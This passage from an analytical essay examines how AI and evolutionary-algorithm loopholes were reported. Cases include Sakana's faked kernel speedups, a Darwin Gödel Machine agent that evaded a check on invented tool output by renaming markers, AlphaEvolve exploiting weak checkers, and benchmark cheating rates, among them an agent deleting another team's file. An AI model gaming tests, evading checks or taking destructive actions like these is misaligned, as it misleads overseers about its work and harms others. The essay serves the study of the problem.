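In September 2025 the team published a revision under a new title, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an updated system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49.

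Averages are sensitive to a few huge values. Lange and colleagues cite METR's finding that about 40 KernelBench tasks are problematic. If 40 of these 200 had loopholes (an assumption made only for illustration), their average speedup would have been

$$\frac{200 \times 3.13 - 160 \times 1.49}{40} \approx 9.7.$$

Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120, so it would not take many of them to produce such an average.

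They describe several flaws in the benchmark. In some tasks, the outputs hardly varied from one test to the next, so a kernel could pass by giving the same answer every time. In others, the correct numbers were tiny. If the test allows an error of 0.00001 and every correct number is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Each task also used a single input configuration, which favoured kernels that worked only for that configuration.

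Their replacement, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with varied inputs and starting values and measures its running time in more than one way. They also used language models to screen out faulty kernels before the slower tests on real hardware. The screening models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so the hardware tests were still needed. On the new benchmark, the evolved kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

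By the three classes used so far, the loophole was a passing mention in the February paper's limitations and became a finding in the September revision, which lists the benchmark's pitfalls as part of its first contribution. But the address of the original announcement now shows only the abstract of the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, without the old claims or the correction. Readers have to find the connection between the two papers elsewhere, for instance in the reference list of *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which identifies the September paper as a revised version of "The AI CUDA Engineer".

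### Loopholes that researchers reported themselves

Other teams found and reported their systems' loopholes themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), whose authors include Lange and Jeff Clune, one of the organisers of the 2018 collection, describes a coding agent that evolves by rewriting its own software. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run a program. Sometimes the model wrote text that looked like the use of a tool when it had not used one.

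The researchers wanted to see whether the agent could evolve to stop doing this. Their software put markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran. The agent lost points if those markers appeared in the model's text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool. One version of the agent reduced the problem and legitimately scored 1.67, but another scored highly without solving it.

One of the code changes printed in the paper replaces the text markers with a different format. That would be enough to defeat the check, which looks for the original markers and would find none, however often the model invented a result. The researchers call this "objective hacking". They had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when they left the code visible. This comparison is more useful than the anecdote alone, because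 other researchers can learn from it that hiding the code helps but isn't sufficient.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to evolve programs that search for mathematical objects. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) illustrates the method with a program that proposes the centres of circles. A fixed checker rejects malformed proposals and computes a radius, which is the score. The mathematician's tasks include designing a checker whose score reflects the intended mathematics.

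That can be hard. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weak checkers. One cause was a condition that should hold everywhere but that the checker tested only at separate points. Suppose a function $f$ must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker looks only at the points $0, \tfrac{1}{n}, \tfrac{2}{n}, \dots, 1$. The function

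$$f(x) = -\sin^2(\pi n x)$$

is zero at each of those points and negative everywhere else, so it passes while breaking the rule almost everywhere. (This example is an illustration and does not come from the paper.) A finer grid doesn't help if the search can find a function that wiggles faster. A sound checker could also require a limit $L$ on how steep the function is. No point is more than $\tfrac{1}{2n}$ from the grid, so if $f$ is at least $\tfrac{L}{2n}$ at every grid point, it can't fall below zero in between.

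Another cause was that cheap, unreliable language models did part of the scoring. In their conclusions, the researchers discuss these problems and describe the choice of checker as critical to the quality of the results.

### Disclosures in 2026

By 2026, papers on kernel optimisation were citing Sakana's loophole as a known hazard. *CUDA Agent* (2026) notes that the earlier work suffered from hacking and discusses how to avoid it. The system is trained by reinforcement learning with only four reward values: −1 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct but slow kernel, 2 for beating ordinary PyTorch and 3 for also beating PyTorch's compiler. A fake 100-fold speedup therefore earns no more than a real twofold one, though a kernel that fools the correctness test could still get the top reward.

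*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) lets its agents edit only the kernel and keeps the tests and data fixed. This stops an agent from rewriting the test, as GenProg's program effectively did when it deleted the trusted file, but it wouldn't have stopped a kernel from returning zero when zero was the expected answer.

Some researchers now make loopholes their main subject. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs on graphics kernels and other algorithms. The researchers compare the agent's improvement on one set of tasks with its performance on tasks it can't see. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of them (16%). They propose repeatedly attacking and repairing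 the benchmarks, much as Mansanne's team suggested for fitness functions in 1999.

The change must have had causes besides public code, because GenProg's patches were online too, and three years passed before critics published their count. Sakana's kernels were probably quicker to check, and the claim of a hundredfold speedup gave engineers a strong reason to try them. Sakana corrected its paper so soon because of outside readers, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve teams chose to report loopholes in their own experiments. They could expect readers to be interested. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares its case with published research on reward hacking, the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning, whereas Sims had no such research to cite in 1994.

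### Publishing how often agents cheat

That audience now also gets regular figures on cheating by AI models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for AISI's cybersecurity tests, based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus.

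In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with a benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark tests AI agents, not evolutionary algorithms, so its rates don't measure how often evolution finds loopholes. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

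If an agent cheats in a share $p_s$ of its runs in scenario $s$, its published rate is the average

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{s=1}^{25} p_s.$$

An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 0.8%, so the shares of runs in which it cheated in each of the 25 scenarios add up to about 20%, and it can't have cheated in more than about a fifth of its runs in any scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%, so it could always cheat in two scenarios or occasionally in many. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

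Gray Swan publishes every result, including low cheating rates that would make poor anecdotes, so readers can see how often agents cheated as well as how. Within a week, Cawley (2026) covered the results for the general technology site TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

But Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that new models aren't trained on them. As a result, outsiders can't rerun the scenarios and look for mistakes the way @main_horse did with Sakana's kernels.

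## What the cases show about publication norms

Reports of loopholes in systems that use language models now reach readers quickly. Sakana AI corrected its announcement within four days, whereas Karl Sims's explanation of his twitching swimmers took 24 years to appear. Lehman and colleagues blame the omission of such stories mainly on how researchers write papers, and the cases offer a way to test that explanation.

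The table lists the main stories. "By 1994" means the event happened in 1994 or earlier, but the exact year is unknown. "About" precedes the year of the paper that the 2018 collection cites for the experiment. A story's class is unknown if a cited paper might mention the loophole. "Unpublished" is provisional, since an earlier account could turn up in a thesis or technical report.

| Story | Year of event | First in print | Outlet | Class |
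|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers that fell over | By 1994 | 1994 | Conference paper | In passing |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | By 1994 | 2018 | The collection | Unpublished |
| Sims's jumpers with colliding corners | By 1994 | 2018 (perhaps 1999, in Hayles's essay) | The collection | Unpublished |
| Khepera controllers that relied on the wrong noise | By 1995 | 1995 | Conference paper | As a finding |
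| Thompson's circuits that copied their input | By 1996 | 1996 | Conference paper | In passing |
| Feldt's overflowing aircraft brakes | 1997 | 2018 | The collection | Unpublished |
| Tic-tac-toe move that crashed opponents | 1997 | 2018 | The collection | Unpublished |
| Impossible piles of rock | By 1999 | 1999 | Symposium paper | As a finding |
| Taylor and Massey's coasting and exploding creatures | 1999–2000 | 2001 | Journal article | As a finding |
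| Bird and Layzell's evolved radio | By 2002 | 2002 | Conference paper | As a finding |
| Ofria's organisms that played dead | By 2005 | 2005 | Magazine | In passing |
| NERO robots that climbed walls | By 2005 | 2018 at the latest | The collection | Unknown |
| Lens more than 20 metres thick | About 2008 | 2018 at the latest | The collection | Unknown |
| Krčah's towers and somersaulting poles | About 2008 | 2018 at the latest | The collection | Unknown |
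| GenProg's web server without POST | By 2009 | 2009 | Conference paper | As a finding |
| GenProg's empty output, deleted file and sleeping programs | By 2013 | 2018 (2013 in slides) | The collection | Unpublished |
| GenProg's crashing PHP patches | By 2013 | 2015 (2013 in slides) | Critics' paper | As a finding |
| Cheney's vibrating soft robots | About 2013 | 2018 at the latest | The collection | Unknown |
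| Networks that relied on alternating food and poison | About 2015 | 2018 at the latest | The collection | Unknown |
| Punch's carbon atoms on one point | Unknown | 2018 | The collection | Unpublished |
| Q*bert's million points | By 2018 | 2018 | Conference paper | As a finding |
| AI CUDA Engineer's memory exploit | 2025 | 2025 | Company paper | In passing, then as a finding |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's defeated check | 2025 | 2025 | Research paper | As a finding |
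| AlphaEvolve's weak checkers | 2025 | 2025 | Research paper | As a finding |

The last four rows date from 2018 onward and are not counted here. Of the other 20 stories, six stayed unpublished, three were mentioned in passing and six were reported as findings. It is unknown which of these groups the remaining five belong to.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how often loopholes went unpublished. Fourteen of the 20 stories come from the 2018 collection, and between six (43%) and 11 (79%) of those had stayed unpublished, depending on the five unknowns. The collection's milder claim, that most unexpected results had not appeared in print, is therefore plausible but not certain for its own loopholes. The other six stories all appeared in print early, but this was inevitable because the table could include only loopholes recorded in a paper or in the collection.

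### The claim that the phenomenon was nowhere in print

Lehman and colleagues' stronger claim, that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", is false if taken literally, because they cite four published exceptions. Judging by the titles, only the seismic team's paper on debugging fitness functions is about a loophole. Peter Bentley's "Is evolution creative?" and Robert Pennock's "Can Darwinian mechanisms make novel discoveries?" concern broader questions about invention. The fourth, by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, is about the organism that counted its steps.

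The sentence comes from a passage warning new researchers that published papers hide how messy research is, so "the phenomenon" could mean the routine of choosing a score, seeing evolution exploit it and trying another. That routine is familiar to experienced researchers but not to beginners.

The claim is still too strong on this reading, because Taylor and Massey described that routine in 2001, going through several measures of swimming and explaining what went wrong with each. But a complaint that nobody had put the cases together would be fair, because none of the papers in the table from before 2018 compares loopholes across laboratories or counts how often they occur.

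Lehman and colleagues give three main reasons why these stories were left out of papers. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think subjective experience has no place in a paper. The surprises were often irrelevant to the research question or got in its way. And by convention, papers report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise.

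### Surprise as a subjective experience

Researchers can report a loophole without saying how they felt about it. Jakobi and colleagues described a simulated robot that turned exactly 90 degrees every time, and their explanation would be just as useful if they had expected the behavior. Researchers could also mention their feelings and still be published. Sims wrote in two papers that he found it amusing to debug a simulator by evolution.

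Lehman and colleagues point out that field biologists often express surprise in the popular press but seldom in their papers. They cite an exception, the 1998 *Nature* paper in which Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues reported that double-stranded RNA can silence genes. That work later won a Nobel Prize.

The story of Ofria's organisms fits the pattern for biologists. The organisms' trick of playing dead first appeared in *Discover*. In *Digital Life and Evolution*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, mrivorey recommended the article and singled out the trick. In *Testing Darwin*, cquark copied text from the article to a forum for computer enthusiasts. The story reached a large audience in writing, but outside the scientific literature.

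A dislike of subjective language may explain why many printed accounts are dry, and perhaps why this story was told to a journalist. It doesn't explain why researchers would leave out the loophole itself, which they could have described just as drily.

### Loopholes that did not fit the research question

The table gives more support to the idea that loopholes were irrelevant to the research. All six stories that appeared as findings helped answer a question in the paper that reported them. The Khepera controllers, for example, showed why the noise in a simulator has to be right. Most of the unpublished loopholes got in the way of what the researchers were trying to do. Sims wanted creatures that moved well, Feldt wanted programs that failed in different ways, and Punch's collaborators wanted a new form of carbon.

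This test is partly circular, because a loophole counts as a finding only if the researchers present it as a result. Asking what they had set out to do is more informative. The seismic team wanted to map rock, and Bird and Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, but both teams wrote about what evolution had given them instead. So whether a loophole was relevant depended partly on what the researchers chose to write about. Feldt could have written about programs that break simulators, and his later work on finding faults suggests that software engineers would have been interested.

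A study of communication between robots involved no loophole, but it shows how narrow this choice can be. Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved small robots, each with a blue light, and rewarded them for finding food and avoiding poison. When the robots had to compete, the researchers expected them to leave their lights off, since a light at the food would help their rivals. Some robots still lit up when they found food, but then drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them. In 2009 the team published a paper on how robots suppress information, but for the robots that hid, Lehman and colleagues cite only a personal communication.

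### Tidy papers and strict reviewers

Some of the papers do leave out the loopholes, as Lehman and colleagues describe. Sims (1994) and Feldt both gave general warnings about faulty simulators but described only the repaired systems.

There is much less evidence about reviewers. None of the 20 stories includes a reviewer who objected to a loophole or an editor who cut one from a paper. The only reviewers in the collection made comments that led to the discovery of doubled genomes in Avida. The 2009 GenProg work frankly described repairs that removed useful features, and it won a distinguished-paper award.

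Authors may leave loopholes out of papers because they expect reviewers to object. Reviews wouldn't show this, but early drafts might, if authors had kept them. Lehman and colleagues don't cite any such drafts. Lack of space could also have been a reason, since Weimer's keynote, for example, took up at most three pages in the proceedings.

### How papers differ from what scientists say

Complaints about tidy papers are much older than the 2018 collection. In a 1963 radio talk, the biologist Peter Medawar asked, "Is the scientific paper a fraud?" He was objecting to the usual order of a paper, not accusing scientists of inventing results. Putting the results before the discussion, he said, suggests that the scientist collected facts with an open mind and then saw what followed from them. He argued that scientists actually start with a hypothesis, which determines which facts they look for,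 and he proposed putting the discussion first. He was arguing from experience, without a count of papers. His remedy also wouldn't get the missing loopholes into papers, because an author could put the discussion first and still leave out every fitness function that had failed.

The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay gave more systematic evidence in *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984). They interviewed biochemists who had spent years arguing about how cells store energy, and compared the interviews with the same scientists' papers. In the papers, the conclusions seemed to follow from the data, but in the interviews the biochemists also talked about intuition, rivalry, personality and practical skill.

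Sims's papers and his later recollections differ in a similar way. But scientists tell both the formal and informal versions for a purpose, so Gilbert and Mulkay did not conclude that the informal one is true. A story that gets a laugh at a conference also leaves things out. Neither work is about evolutionary computation, so they show that the gap between talk and print is common in science, but not that it hid loopholes in this field.

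### Counts of positive results

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the file-drawer problem in a 1979 paper in *Psychological Bulletin*. In his extreme example, journals publish the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in file drawers. He also calculated how many unpublished studies with an average effect of zero it would take to cancel a published result. If $k$ published studies have standard scores $Z_i$, the number is

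$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_i Z_i\right)^2}{2.706} - k.$$

The constant 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test. Ten studies that each have a score of 2 give $400/2.706 - 10$, or about 138 hidden studies.

This calculation doesn't apply to loopholes, because a loophole first appears as an excellent score rather than a null result. The researchers then usually fix the problem and publish the experiment, so only one episode is missing from the published study.

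Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, examined more than 4,600 papers from across science, published between 1990 and 2007, whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis. The share reporting support for the hypothesis grew by over 22% in relative terms, from 70% to 86%, according to de Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*.

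De Winter and Dodou also criticised Fanelli's study because he had known each paper's discipline when he classified its result, and because the average shares of positive results in the physical and social sciences were close, at 78.3% and 81.5%. Their automatic search of abstracts from 1990 to 2013 found that the trend depended on the wording they searched for. The phrase "significant difference" and its variants became 1.5 times as common, and "no significant difference" only 1.1 times. But reports of $p > 0.05$, the usual sign of a non-significant result, became 4.8 times as common, while reports of $p < 0.05$ became only 1.4 times as common. The evidence therefore shows that positive results are common, but doesn't establish that negative ones are disappearing.

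An earlier study includes computer science as a separate category. Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, found that 84% of 2,434 papers reported full or partial support for their hypothesis. His statistical model compares each discipline with space science, where the odds of a positive result were 2.355 to 1 for papers testing one hypothesis. For computer science he estimated odds 2.036 times as high, which implies a share of

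$$\frac{2.355 \times 2.036}{1 + 2.355 \times 2.036} \approx 0.83.$$

The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the multiplier is 0.95 to 4.37, so computer science might not differ from space science, which had the lowest share of any discipline at 70%. Fanelli also searched journals for papers with variations on "test the hypothesis". Many papers in evolutionary computation instead propose an algorithm and compare it with others, often at a conference, and his search would have missed them.

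Psychology offers a better comparison, because some of its journals now accept papers, called Registered Reports, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

A rough calculation (not theirs) shows how large that difference is. Suppose both groups test equally plausible hypotheses, every positive result reaches print and a share $s$ of negative results does. Then

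$$\frac{0.44}{0.44 + 0.56\,s} = 0.96,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.03$. Only about one negative result in 30 would reach print. The true share is probably higher, since authors of Registered Reports may test riskier ideas and authors of ordinary papers may turn weak results into positive ones.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations about fluids. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises their main result. Of 82 articles, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning a comparison with a poor version of the standard method. Their own paper, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), also reports that of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and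 none mentioned only negative ones.

Published papers also leave things out. In one sample of 60 articles that compared the accuracy of a new method with that of a standard solver, only seven also compared their efficiency. This resembles the omission of loopholes more closely than an unpublished study does, because the paper was published without the awkward part.

*Reproducibility* (2025) suggests why negative results rarely appear in AI research: journals reject them, they take time to write up, few people cite them, and funders prefer good news. These are stronger reasons not to write a whole paper about a loophole than to leave a sentence about one out of a paper the team is already writing.

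Computational researchers have started to respond. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop for unexpected negative results held at a leading machine-learning conference. The paper also credits a 2015 pilot study with the first formal account of publication bias in research on computational methods.

### Algorithms that race each other

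Hooker's (1995) critique of algorithm research, *Testing Heuristics*, fits the cases better than these counts do. It is about search algorithms whose performance is too hard to predict by mathematics alone, a description that covers evolutionary algorithms. Hooker compared most experiments on such algorithms to track meets, which show which algorithm is faster but not why. If a new algorithm beats its rivals, its inventor submits a paper, and if it loses, the inventor writes it off as a failure.

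According to Hooker, researchers learn most while they are still adjusting the design, but they do this work informally and without controls because only the final performance comparison gets published. Many of the loopholes turned up at this stage. Sims, for example, found several while he was still building his simulator.

Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead. One of his examples is a study of the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every formula in a set true. Many programs for this problem set one variable to true and then to false, and use a branching rule to decide which variable to try next. The study tested two explanations of why some rules work better than others. Experiments refuted the first, that good rules pick the branch most likely to contain a solution. The results agreed with the predictions of the second,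 that good rules simplify the problem as much as possible. Hooker noted that the study contributed nothing by conventional standards, because other programs had been faster.

His paper is an argument, not a survey. He admits that he deliberately made his description stark, and says that practice had begun to improve.

Gusz Eiben and Márk Jelasity made similar criticisms from within the field in *A critical note on experimental research methodology in EC* (2002), which addressed the practice of the time, including reproducibility and the documentation of research. They presented it at the conference where Bird and Layzell described their evolved radio. Their paper is the only outside evidence here that is specifically about evolutionary computation. It shows that people in the field were worried about its experimental methods 16 years before the collection, but it isn't direct evidence that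 those methods kept loopholes out of print.

### Prizes for rivalling humans

The annual competition in which GenProg won its gold medal has given cash prizes for "human-competitive" results since 2004. An entry can qualify, for example, by matching a patented invention or winning a regulated contest against people. The prizes give researchers a reason to present an evolved design as a success.

The incentive may have affected two of the projects in the table. The collection's source for the lens more than 20 metres thick is "Human-competitive lens system design with evolution strategies". GenProg won a prize before anyone had systematically studied the quality of its repairs. But one of the prize-winning papers had reported that GenProg removed features, so hopes of a prize didn't keep that loophole from being published.

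A bigger problem for this explanation is that Sims, Feldt and the tic-tac-toe student encountered their loopholes in the 1990s, before the competition existed.

### Bugs that were not worth a paper

Perhaps researchers left loopholes out because each one taught them little that applied beyond their own program. The table partly supports this, since at least four of the six unpublished loopholes involve bugs: Sims's integration error, his collision error, Feldt's overflow and the tic-tac-toe programs that ran out of memory. Bad measures are more common among the published loopholes, such as the falling walkers, the piles of rock and the server without POST. A bug in one simulator need not affect anyone else once a programmer fixes it, but a bad measure can mislead the next team as well. Krčah found that tall bodies exploited his scoring more than a decade after Sims had published his precaution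 against them.

Similar bugs recur in different code. Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots both gained energy because their simulators' time steps were too large. Rerunning the winner with smaller steps to see whether it still won would have helped both researchers.

A related and persuasive explanation is that fixing a loophole is ordinary debugging, which programmers do every day without publishing it. When a failed drug trial goes unpublished, the published evidence makes the drug look better than it is. Sims's omission of the twitching swimmers didn't bias his results in this way, because he had fixed the simulator before evolving the final creatures, though it did deprive other researchers of a useful warning. GenProg's PHP patches were different, because the fault was still there when the team counted its successes.

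Loopholes also come to light differently from ordinary bugs. A bug that requires a rare combination of inputs might never appear in normal use. In an evolutionary algorithm, a candidate that triggers the bug and scores well leaves more copies, so candidates that exploit it can soon dominate the population. Because this is true of the method in general, it would have justified a sentence or two in a paper even when the bug itself was trivial.

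### Different names for the same problem

The published cases were also hard to connect. Jakobi and colleagues wrote about the reality gap, the seismic team about debugging, Taylor and Massey about the pitfalls of physics engines, and researchers in program repair about overfitting. Someone who searched for one of these terms would probably have missed the papers that used the others.

More general ideas were available in other fields. The psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart had both described how a measure becomes unreliable when people are under pressure to improve it. Biologists who evolve proteins in the laboratory have a first rule, quoted by Lehman and colleagues: "you get what you select for". They often select for something quick to measure instead of the property they want, and get molecules that do well only on the quick measure. The 2018 collection makes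 these connections, but the earlier papers on loopholes generally treat each problem as specific to their own subject.

Unlike the loopholes passed on by word of mouth, bloat, the growth of useless code in evolved programs, was discussed in papers. Lee Altenberg published an explanation in 1994, and Peter Nordin and colleagues followed with work on useless code in 1996. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli published "Fitness causes bloat" in 1998. In 2006 Sean Luke and Liviu Panait compared several ways of controlling bloat, and in 2009 Sara Silva and Ernesto Costa reviewed the competing theories.

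Bloat was easier to study because researchers could measure it by counting instructions, and it was expensive enough that they couldn't ignore it. Langdon called a paper in 2000 "Quadratic bloat in genetic programming". If program length grows with the square of the generation number $g$, and testing time is proportional to length, then testing $G$ generations takes a total time of about

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} c\,g^2 \approx \frac{c\,G^3}{3},$$

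where $c$ is a constant. Making a run twice as long therefore makes it about eight times as expensive.

Bloat was an unwelcome effect of selection, though not quite a loophole, and the field published a great deal about it. Jeff Clune and colleagues also published a 2008 paper whose title begins "Natural selection fails to optimize mutation rates". Reviewers evidently accepted papers about evolution going wrong when the authors could measure the problem and show that it was general. A blanket preference for success therefore doesn't explain well why nobody studied loopholes in the same way. The lack of a shared way to measure them probably mattered more.

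### What a systematic study would have needed

Researchers could have measured how often loopholes occur if they had defined success separately from the score. For Krčah's jumpers, they might have specified in advance that a jump counts only if a creature pushes itself off the ground and its whole body is in the air at once. Any winning creature that scored high without meeting this definition would then count as having exploited a loophole, whether or not it surprised anyone. Researchers would also have had to keep records of every run, including the uneventful ones, because they would need the total number of runs to calculate a rate.

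Somebody would have had to watch the winners, and one observer might miss things. Two people working separately can estimate how many loopholes both have missed. If one finds $a$ loopholes, the other finds $b$, and $c$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{c}.$$

With 12 loopholes on one list, 10 on the other and 8 on both, the estimated total is 15. The two observers have found 14 different loopholes between them, so they have probably missed about one. The method assumes that each observer is equally likely to notice any loophole, so it will underestimate the total if some are hard for everybody to see.

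To learn what causes loopholes, the researchers could have run the kind of experiment Hooker recommended, varying several conditions and testing every combination. With jumping creatures, they might have compared three fitness functions, two time-step sizes, and runs of 50 or 100 generations. Testing each of the 12 combinations 20 times would take 240 runs. Each fitness function would then have 80 runs, enough to estimate a loophole rate near 50% to within about 11 percentage points. Repeating the experiment in a second simulator would show whether the results depended on bugs in the first.

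The experiment would have needed a lot of computing time, but it was feasible. Sims needed about three hours for 100 generations, so the 240 runs would have taken about 540 hours on his 32 processors, or a little over three weeks, and longer with the smaller time steps. Jakobi and colleagues ran a similar but smaller comparison in 1995, with three noise levels on two tasks. With a written definition of a loophole, they could have counted loopholes as well.
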